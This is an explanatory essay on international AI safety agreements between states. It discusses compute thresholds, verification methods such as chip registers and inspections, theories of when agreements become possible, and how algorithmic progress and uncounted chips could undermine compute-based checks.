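# Anticipating closing windows for international AI safety agreements

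## AI agreements, the checks they need and the analysts who might warn about them

International AI safety agreements are commitments between states to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Few exist, and most of those under discussion are still proposals. The dangers include criminals or armies using AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and accidents in which people lose control of an AI system altogether. Those who want treaties as well as national laws usually argue that such harm crosses borders, that the AI hardware industry is global, and that a state afraid of falling behind its rivals will skimp on safety. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found these reasons throughout the proposals published since 2023.

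A government will give up some freedom of action under an agreement only if it can check that the others are complying, which is called verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares agreements without verification to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but neither dares to. Better verification can make cooperation possible. Toward the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more kinds of arms control realistic, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Verification can also get worse, and political attitudes can change, so an agreement that states could have reached in one year may be impossible a few years later. People who work on AI policy then say that a window has closed.

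### Compute and how to count it

Developers train a modern AI model by using chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a huge body of examples. The computing power used to train a model and later run it is called compute, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds.

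Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it uses about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Governments have already set training thresholds on this scale. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, told developers to report runs above 10²⁶. The developer in the example would fall under the European rule but not the American one. Scholefield and colleagues also compared four treaty proposals, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. Most of them set the threshold far lower than the two governments did, so the same 10,000 chips would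 reach it much sooner.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's proposal | under two minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge's proposal | under three hours |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues' proposal | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal; EU AI Act | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 | 116 days |

A compute threshold filters for models that may be dangerous, because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model may be a more dangerous one. Researchers call the link between compute and capability a scaling law, though it rests only on observation. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and experts disagree about whether to count the compute that developers spend on refining and running a model after the main training run. Better algorithms also get more out of the same number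 of operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet every year to revise their thresholds, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months.

Compute governance means regulating AI through chips and data centres. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are harder to regulate because anyone can copy them in moments and carry them over a border unseen, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for the United Nations, argues for starting with chips because large-scale development requires them, the data centres that house them are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and inspectors can count them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent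 of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the consent of relatively few firms and governments.

Counting a country's chips does not show what they are being used for. Satellite photographs and spying, which need no permission, can show the rough size of its data centres and power plants, but seldom which computations the data centres run. Harack and colleagues explain that verifying this requires the inspected state to cooperate and offer proof. They call the resulting problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the access that would convince an inspector could also expose military or commercial secrets.

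### Five kinds of agreement

The agreements differ in how much a state gives up by joining. States give up the least with incident notification, in which governments promise to tell each other when an AI system does something dangerous, so that, for example, neither mistakes a malfunction for an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such notifications. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI.

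A party to such a channel has to check only that a message is genuine and reasonably complete. Under a binding duty to report every incident, each side would also need some way of discovering incidents that the other had hidden. Harack and colleagues considered agreements to detect and respond to emergencies in each other's computations. They judged that such agreements could not be verified with the tools that existed when they wrote, and answered "maybe" to whether they could be after five years of serious effort.

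Shared testing standards go a step further by having states agree on how developers should test a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before releasing it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for such tests, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices needs no verification, but under a common standard each party has to check that the other ran the tests, ran them on the model it later released, and reported the true scores.

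The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one technique that might help, confidential computing, which some recent chips already support. The developer supplies the model, the examiner supplies the questions, and both inspect the program that runs the test. Both learn the result without revealing the model or the questions to the other side. The board doubts that this protection would withstand every attack a determined state could make. The tests themselves also have limits. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a question can shift a model's score significantly, and that the UK's AI institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

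Governments can also ban a particular use of AI without restricting the technology itself. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told reporters that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. To verify such a promise, each party would have to examine the other's command systems to learn whether an officer weighs each decision or merely presses a button. The same drone may fly with or without a human in charge, depending on its software. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years of work, because the weapons are mobile and armies keep their operation secret.

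Under agreements that limit training, states set a compute threshold above which developers may not train a model, or may do so only under supervision. A party then has to check where the large clusters of chips are and what jobs they run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a modest version in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. Scholefield and colleagues propose a stricter treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit any model above the threshold and could order a halt if they found the risk unacceptable.

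The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter still. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and have inspectors locate, track and monitor AI chips. Negotiators would have many measures to choose from. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), named after the most common type of AI chip, sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals, one of which lists as many as a hundred.

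Harack and colleagues think that rival states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could within about five years, if they installed purpose-built monitoring hardware and set up a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites. The estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected for checks inside the hardware vary much more. The most optimistic is that mass production could begin after two years and some tens of millions of dollars, while some experts think such checks are impossible. Even on the most optimistic estimate, governments that want such an agreement have to start building well before they sign it.

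The most demanding proposal is a mutual pause, in which the leading states stop advancing the most capable models. Its supporters first have to define what stops. *AI breakout time* lists several possibilities: freezing every company where it stands, forbidding models above a dangerous level of capability, capping the chips that any one owner may hold, or capping the compute in one run. The caps on chips and compute would need the checks already described, while a capability limit would depend on tests that remain unreliable.

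Chips are also only part of the problem, since researchers can find better algorithms without a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore treats controls on chips and restrictions on research as equally necessary. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but would have to stop research into stronger ones. A party would then have to check what thousands of skilled people are working on. The 2025 draft treaty also restricts research, and would count the appearance of new AI methods as evidence that somebody had broken the restrictions.

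Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, the United States and China would halt progress in AI software just before AI systems could drastically speed up their own improvement, but would keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the extra chips would make this self-improvement much faster if the deal broke down.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the parties to a pause should also be able to tell unambiguously when the condition for relaxing the limits has been met, but this is hard because progress in safety research can't be counted the way chips can. A precise condition is likely to be crude. States will also want a way out in case their view of the risks changes, and a treaty that leaves them too little freedom makes cheating more likely.

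Agreements ranging from notification to a pause require states to give up progressively more, but they don't become progressively harder to verify. A rule about military decisions would require less of a state than a cap on training, yet the cap would be easier to verify. The promises governments are willing to make may therefore be ones nobody can check. The 2025 draft treaty is meant to get around this by proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so that states can begin before they have the political will for the whole treaty.

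### Analysts, officials and outsiders

Government intelligence analysts study information about other countries from agents, satellites, intercepted messages and public documents. They judge what it means and how confident they can be, then report to the officials who decide what to do. Before a round of AI talks, an American analyst might report, with supporting evidence, that China would probably accept an incident channel and probably refuse foreign inspectors in its data centres. The president and the negotiators would then decide whether to propose inspectors anyway.

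By convention, analysts don't give advice on that choice. People who argue for a treaty gain a stake in the evidence that it is feasible, so officials soon learn to discount what they report. Officials also know things the analyst may not, such as what their own side is ready to trade and what the legislature would approve.

Under this division of labour, foreign intelligence analysts focus on other countries and would not ordinarily study domestic changes that can put an agreement out of reach. For example, politics at home may turn against an agreement, or engineers at a domestic company may find a way to train models without inspectors detecting it.

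Researchers and scientific panels outside government can do some of that work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board comes close to the analyst's role, since its brief assesses whether verification is technically feasible and leaves the political obstacles for others to judge. University and think-tank researchers usually give advice more freely. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an article by a Tsinghua University researcher, called it remarkable that China and the United States had gone more than two years without official AI talks, and urged practical cooperation alongside competition. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written the same month for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, examined what the planned incident line meant for reducing risk between the two countries.

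Outsiders like these can speak in public and can study their own government as well as the other side's. They lack secret information, and most have no regular meetings with decision-makers. Because they also recommend policies, a minister they warn that time is short has to separate their forecast from the policies they favor.

Time may be short for some of the five kinds. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the AI company Anthropic called for a global pause, arguing that once AI systems can develop their own successors, progress could outpace governments' ability to respond and the chance to intervene could be lost. Politics also limits what can be agreed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control. If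 an agreement is possible now but will not be in three years, somebody has to notice early enough for leaders to act. Chip engineers, diplomats and students of domestic politics each see part of the evidence, but no one is clearly responsible for putting it together. This leaves open who should do so and how they should tell a leader who has not asked.

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel and had a general understanding about the role of humans in military decisions. Neither government had explained how that understanding would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two countries had no binding agreement limiting AI, and their presidents were due to meet again in the middle of the month.

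## What a window is and how one closes

The window for an AI agreement is open while the parties can check each other's compliance, every state the agreement needs could accept it, and it would still take effect soon enough to matter. The window closes, permanently or temporarily, when any one of these conditions fails.

Suppose inspectors could verify a cap on training runs from 2028 until 2033, when developers learn to hide large runs. Washington and Beijing would both accept the cap from 2027 until 2030, when a new leader in one of them rejects it. The cap would be useful until 2032, when a company finishes training the kind of model the negotiators wanted to prevent. The window then runs from 2028 to 2030, opening when the last of the three conditions begins to hold and closing when the first one stops. If the new leader rejected the cap at the end of 2027 instead, there would be no window,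 even though each condition would have held for a time.

The conditions also affect one another. A state that can check its rival is more likely to accept a deal with it, so an analyst who gives each of the three conditions an 80 per cent chance of holding in a certain year cannot simply multiply the figures to get 51 per cent. Whether a deal can be checked depends on how much access each side will allow. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Soviet leaders long resisted inspections, partly because they feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system. In the mid-1980s they decided that they needed less secrecy, which made some agreements easier to check without any new instrument. Satellites had already let each superpower verify certain limits in the 1970s without sending anyone to the other's bases.

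States don't have to be on good terms to accept an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the SALT I agreements on nuclear arms during the relaxed relations of 1972, but they negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles amid great tension. Egel and Vaynman conclude that there is no perfect moment for arms control. States also don't have to want the same thing from an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: reducing arms and the influence of those who profit from them, making a first strike less tempting, and gaining an advantage over a dangerous rival. In that account, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences served all three. To judge whether a state could accept a deal, an analyst therefore has to look for that state's own reasons.

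### One window for each agreement

Each window applies to a particular agreement. If developers learned to spread a training run over many small data centres, inspectors might no longer be able to enforce a cap on training, but governments could still notify each other of incidents. A serious accident could open one window while closing another. Governments might become willing to accept compulsory incident reports just as it became too late to ban the model that caused the accident.

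The window also depends on the agreement's terms. If negotiators raise a cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with 10,000 chips needs months to break it instead of a day or so. A longer run is harder to hide, and inspectors could probably enforce the higher cap for more years. But it would also let developers train stronger models, so it might come too late to prevent the dangerous ones. Nobody can test the claim that "the window for AI governance is closing" without knowing which agreement it refers to.

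### Policy windows, ripeness, junctures and deadlines

The best-known theory of windows, which the political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984, explains how issues get onto a government's agenda. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes its three separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, policy ideas developed inside and outside government, and politics. A policy window is an often brief chance to join them. Policy entrepreneurs do this by spending years promoting a proposal and trying to attach it to whatever problem has just become urgent. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution has to exist beforehand, because attention often jumps to another problem before anyone could work one out from scratch. They write that most policy windows close before anyone has the chance to use them.

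Kingdon's theory helps explain when a government might accept an AI agreement, but an agreement needs at least two governments, and their policy windows may not overlap. Political attention also doesn't help if there is no way to verify a deal. After a frightening accident, ministers might focus on AI for a month, find that the only treaty on offer depends on monitoring hardware nobody has built, and move on. Even a single government's window may be narrow. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the Obama administration's new approach to military-run Myanmar in 2009, argues that policy windows vary in size and may be harder to exploit than success stories suggest.

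Diplomats talk of a conflict being ripe for settlement. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) defines a conflict as ripe when both sides believe that they are stuck in a painful deadlock they cannot escape by escalating, and that a negotiated way out is possible. Zartman calls the deadlock a mutually hurting stalemate. For example, the American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years trying to mediate the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. Crocker thought the conflict became ripe in late 1987, when both sides were escalating, and the battles that followed ended in a draw.

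Zartman regards ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for starting talks. Ripeness depends on perception, so parties that believe they are in a hurting stalemate are in one, however weak the evidence. But believing that an agreement can be checked doesn't make it checkable, because a state that wrongly thinks it could find a hidden data centre will miss it.

Rivals in AI don't obviously face a stalemate, since each can hope to win by building faster. Zartman allows that an approaching catastrophe can take the place of present pain, as in the South African negotiations of 1990 to 1994. But parties usually recognise a stalemate only after they have tried everything else. If the means of checking an AI agreement disappear early, the parties may be ready to talk only after a verifiable agreement has become impossible. In a later version of the theory, Zartman (2007, *Negotiation and Conflict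 Management*) adds that the parties must turn the way out into an agreement that attracts both of them. An AI agreement might have to depend mostly on that attraction, at least until an accident made the race painful.

Historians and political scientists also use the term "critical junctures", which Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a later outcome. The period must be short compared with what follows, so a decade could be a critical juncture for something that happened a century later, but not for something that happened the next year. They also insist on naming the institution, because a critical juncture for a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged. Windows are tied to particular agreements for much the same reason.

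A critical juncture is about how much a choice matters, while a window is about whether an agreement is possible, so two governments could use a window to agree on an incident channel without changing much. Capoccia and Kelemen also exclude tipping points, where a cause builds up for years until it suddenly produces its effect, from critical junctures. A window can close that way, for example if chips spread to more and more owners until inspectors lose track of them. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that a critical juncture may end with the old arrangement restored, so scholars who study only the cases that ended in change will reach biased conclusions. Similarly, someone who studied only signed treaties would overestimate how often states use their windows.

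An ordinary deadline is a date that people have chosen and can usually change. In 2021, for example, the United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The presidents' meeting in mid-December 2026 is a deadline for officials who want something ready to announce, but an agreement that is not ready by then may be just as possible in January. The years in which satellites can spot a large data centre are a window. Governments cannot extend it by signing an agreement, and it can close on a date that nobody has set.

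### Closings that reverse and closings that don't

Windows that close for political reasons are the most likely to reopen, because leaders and their fears change. Kingdon compared a policy window to a spacecraft's launch window. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes the policy scholar Brunner as saying that a crew that misses the launch window has to wait until the alignment is right again. The ability to check compliance with an agreement can also return if engineers invent a better instrument.

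Other windows close permanently. Once someone has put a trained model online for anyone to download, no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted, so an agreement to keep that model out of private hands can never be verified. Once someone has built a technology, it is too late to agree never to build it, though an agreement about how to use it might still come in time.

A closing that reverses can still prevent an agreement if another condition runs out in the meantime. In the example of the cap on training, a friendlier leader who takes office in 2034 would come too late, because inspectors would have lost the ability to find hidden runs in 2033. An analyst therefore has to compare the likely length of an interruption with the time left on the other conditions. A four-year political closing may only delay an incident channel but prevent a cap on training altogether.

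Some closings fall between permanent and temporary because they get harder to reverse each year. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of these in 1980, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do to justify controlling it. Later the harm is plain, but by then companies, workers and customers depend on the technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that control by this stage "has become costly and slow".

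At first, governments won't accept restrictions against a danger that no one can demonstrate. By the time they would, the restrictions come too late, or an industry has grown strong enough to block them. Taken strictly, the dilemma means that restrictions are never both achievable and early enough to work, so no window ever opens.

History does not support so strict a reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, points out that rich democracies let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up later. They also controlled civil nuclear power, even though serious accidents are too rare for regulators to learn much from them, because the danger lay in a small number of facilities with competent operators and nearly everybody agreed that it needed controlling. The article adds that regulators can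 catch up only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible, and many advocates of AI treaties doubt that AI meets this condition.

Developers train the largest AI models in a few big data centres, much as utilities generate nuclear power in a few reactors. But the article lists risks from diffuse and loosely defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and that description fits AI in everyday use better than it fits nuclear power. States should therefore find it easier to control training than use, as long as training stays concentrated.

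Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite Collingridge's dilemma tend to neglect his remedies, which include keeping options open and managing entrenchment. For AI, governments could pay for monitoring hardware before they agree on any rule for it to enforce. They could do this without settling how dangerous AI is, and a later government could still choose a verified cap.

### Three hard cases

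The definition allows a window to reopen, but the same agreement may have different effects the second time. In 2028 a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might affect a few dozen companies. If chips keep getting cheaper, the same cap in 2034 might affect thousands, and inspectors would have much more work. An analyst should therefore treat the later cap as a new proposal and test all three conditions again. The earlier failure may also have made the second chance less likely. Zartman observes that parties that fail to seize a ripe moment often lose faith in a negotiated way out or regain hope of winning.

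Inspectors could verify some other proposals, and these would come in time, but no party would ever have signed them, so they never had a window. Deciding whether parties could have signed an agreement depends on how strictly "could" is read. Read strictly, it means every failed negotiation was bound to fail, since the parties did not sign, while a loose reading makes any treaty acceptable under some imaginable leader. A workable rule is that whoever claims there was a window has to name the concession or change of leader that would have brought each party to sign, and show that it was within reach.

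One's own side may have to make the concession. Egel and Vaynman complain that American officials treat limits on missile defence as non-negotiable, yet wonder what would persuade Russia to limit its weapons. Leaders' statements are also evidence of whether a window is open, particularly when they change. Trump's warning in Shenzhen about regulation counts against an early window for a cap on training, but not against one for an incident channel, which the two governments had already agreed to set up.

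A party may also announce a closing window only to force a signature. Suppose one government says its offer expires on Friday. If it really will withdraw the offer, the agreement stops being acceptable on Friday and the window is real, even though one of the parties created it. If the government is bluffing, Friday is only a deadline. The other side may struggle to tell which, because states do not always negotiate in order to agree. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes governments using arms talks to pursue their own competitive aims. Zartman notes that a party may negotiate merely to rest and rearm, and that the same person sometimes has both sincere and insincere motives.

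When a negotiator says that a window is closing, it helps to ask whether the cause is outside the negotiator's control. The other side can check a claim about a coming election, but it has to take on trust a claim that the president is losing patience. It should also consider who gains from haste, because a party with less time to study the terms is more likely to sign bad ones.

### The argument in four premises

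People who warn that a window is closing usually rely on an argument with four premises, though they seldom state all of them:

1. The parties can check the agreement now, or will be able to soon.
2. After about a certain date, they will no longer be able to check it, or will no longer accept it.
3. Preparing the agreement takes so long that the parties will lose it if they wait.
4. The parties would sign the agreement if it were ready.

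The four premises imply that leaders who want the agreement have to start preparing it now, but not that they should want it. Someone could accept all four and still think that a cap on training would do more harm than good.

The first premise is mainly for engineers to assess, and the fourth for people who study the governments concerned. The third depends on the lead time, or the time needed to build and negotiate whatever the agreement requires. The second can be technical or political, and the political version may make the fourth less plausible. If support for a treaty is weak enough to vanish within two years, the parties may not sign even if the text is ready, or may sign and then abandon it.

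The technical version has a different problem. If inspectors will be unable to check a cap after 2033, signing in 2029 rather than 2034 does not by itself change that. An early signature is worth having only if it does some good before 2033 or changes what happens afterwards. For example, inspectors could begin registering chips as they left the factory, which would let them follow chips that they would never find once the chips had scattered. Early signatures have outlasted political closings before. Egel and Vaynman give the example of the Vienna Document, one of several European agreements on military openness from the end of the Cold War, which went on reducing risks in the region after relations between Washington and Moscow had soured. Advocates of the closing-window argument therefore need to explain why signing before the date would leave the parties better off after it, and they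 often don't.

The most serious objection is that any advocate can make a "now or never" argument of this form. The same four premises can be used to argue for a good treaty, a bad treaty, or a plan to build AI as fast as possible before a rival catches up. Policy entrepreneurs have a strong incentive to use them. Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, advises advocates to have a "pet proposal" ready for when a policy window opens, and someone who has kept a proposal ready for years will tend to see windows too readily.

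A warning that a window is closing can rarely be shown to be a false alarm. If leaders act in time, the advocate who gave the warning can take credit. If they don't, and an agreement is still possible five years later, the advocate can say it is weaker than the earlier one would have been, and nobody can test that claim. Kingdon's comparison of policy windows to launch windows also suggests that advocates often exaggerate when they say a missed window will never reopen.

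The objection is right that the form of the argument deserves no weight by itself, but such arguments are not all equally bad, because some can be shown to be wrong and others can't. An advocate may name a particular agreement, give a date, explain what will cause the closing, and say beforehand what evidence would show that the date was mistaken. Another may say that time is running out and move the date whenever it passes. Claims about political mood are the easiest to adjust afterwards. If the claim is that inspectors will lose the ability to detect a training run of a certain size by some date, chip engineers with no stake in the treaty can say whether that date is plausible.

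## How compute-based checks can stop working

The closing-window argument rests on two technical claims, that states can check each other's AI training now or will be able to soon, and that they will lose this ability after some date. Both claims depend on what makes a large training run hard to hide.

### Why a large training run is visible

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories make them, and the chips need a fast type of memory that few companies produce. A government that registered chips as they left the factory would therefore start with a nearly complete count.

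The developer then has to house the chips. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies, costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Satellites can photograph such a site, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat. Once inspectors have counted the chips, they can calculate the largest training run the site could have carried out in a given time.

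Compute is also concentrated in a few countries and companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, so an agreement between the two would cover more than four fifths of it. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Smaller training runs are much harder to detect from their electricity use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than a six-thousandth of what a one-gigawatt site draws. Inspectors also can't use electricity use to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how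 often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

### How inspectors would check, and when they could

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a three-step procedure. The parties first locate the chips, then rule out sites that could not support a large training run. At each remaining site, the operator keeps a record of how its chips have been used, and inspectors confirm enough of it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

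The last step is demanding. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so inspectors would have to account for almost 99 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the cap were ten times lower, they would have to account for almost 99.9 per cent.

Inspectors could confirm the register by repeating a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues explain how to do this without exposing secrets. Devices in the network produce a cryptographic commitment for the data that passes through, a short code that can later be used to verify the data but doesn't reveal it. The operator later supplies the data to the trusted data centre, where a program checks that it matches the code and that the job followed the rules, then gives the other side only the result.

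The methods differ greatly in how soon governments could use them.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but only for rented chips | Ansari |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | That declared chips exist and stay in place | Usable now, if the state grants access | Scher and Thiergart |
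| Software that classifies jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | 95 per cent accurate with cooperative operators; untested against deliberate evasion | Ansari |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Which data and programs the chips handled | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared job | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
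| Meters built into new chips | How many operations a chip has performed | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread | Ansari |

These are researchers' estimates, and they assume that somebody funds and starts the work. If nobody does, a device can remain two years away for a long time. Scher and Thiergart made their estimate for secure processors in November 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed such designs among the mechanisms without working prototypes.

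Ansari also found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari proposes a lower standard, under which chips would not have to resist every attack as long as tampering left traces that inspectors could find, much like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

The first premise therefore holds today only if governments accept physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often replace missing technology, so two governments that wanted a cap badly enough could send inspectors into each other's data centres now, but governments that won't admit inspectors will have to wait for the technology.

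### A treaty with two thresholds and a research ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest attempt to turn these checks into a treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to halt the development of AI smarter than people until someone knows how to make it safe. Under the draft treaty, runs between 10²² FLOP and the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

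The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep a large group of chips outside a monitored site. The suggested limit is 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect most universities and small businesses.

The two limits work together because a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could in theory break the ban, but only very slowly. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so 16 of them running perfectly would take about a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At half that efficiency, which is more realistic, they would take two years.

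### Better algorithms

The main threat to this arrangement is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on past language models, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

The table below applies that rate to a model that needs exactly 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty takes effect. The last column assumes that the chips run at full speed.

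| Years after the treaty takes effect | Compute needed for the same ability (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 40 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 13 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 36 hours |

After a little over four years, the compute needed to train the model would fall below the treaty's lower threshold, and anyone with 16 chips could legally train it in a few days without telling anybody.

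Governments could keep lowering the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel do so whenever a new model uses less compute to match the previous best on a broad set of tests. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in parliament. Lowering the threshold would keep the rule relevant, but inspectors would have to account for a larger share of chip-hours and look for smaller clusters, and eventually check ordinary computers.

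The MIRI researchers want to restrict research as well as chips, for three reasons. First, steady progress in algorithms would make any tolerable inspection system useless within a few years. Second, progress also comes in jumps, which might give inspectors little warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, or nearly two years' progress at once. Third, someone might find an entirely different way of building AI that needs far fewer chips.

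Inspectors can't enforce the research ban by monitoring chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, half the number the MIRI treaty would let anyone own unmonitored. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who wanted to confirm their results would need more chips and would be easier to notice. Still, much of the work that drives down the table's figures would be practically impossible for inspectors to detect.

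The checks would have to focus on people. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, and suggests rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and resident inspectors like those stationed in American nuclear plants. It guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a ban that left 10 per cent of the effort would stretch the four years in the table to about forty.

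Nobody knows whether progress would slow in proportion, and the paper calls its own figure speculative. The threefold rate was measured from past progress, and it is conjecture that a ban could hold it down. The paper also predicts that AI systems will soon do much of the research. These systems are easy to copy and harder to find than scientists, although governments could monitor them closely with fewer legal and moral objections.

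### Cheaper capability

The price of using AI is falling much faster than the compute needed to train it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

Putting 13 in place of 3 in the table above would be a mistake, because these figures measure what customers pay to run a finished model on a set of test questions. That price also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies. The figures don't measure how much compute a developer needs to train the model, and a change in the price doesn't make a large training run harder to detect.

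Falling prices let more people use an ability once somebody has created it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were no more than a year behind the leading models. Inspectors can't practically watch everyone's home computer. MIRI's researchers give this as a reason to act early. Until somebody trains a dangerous model, controlling training is enough, but afterwards governments would also have to control who runs it, which needs much more intrusive checks.

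### Chips that nobody has counted

A register that counts chips as they leave the factory covers only those made after it begins. Earlier chips are already in data centres, warehouses and universities around the world. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, each year governments delay will leave roughly two and a half times as much computing power outside the register.

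Smuggling gives some idea of how inaccurate an initial count of chips could be. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

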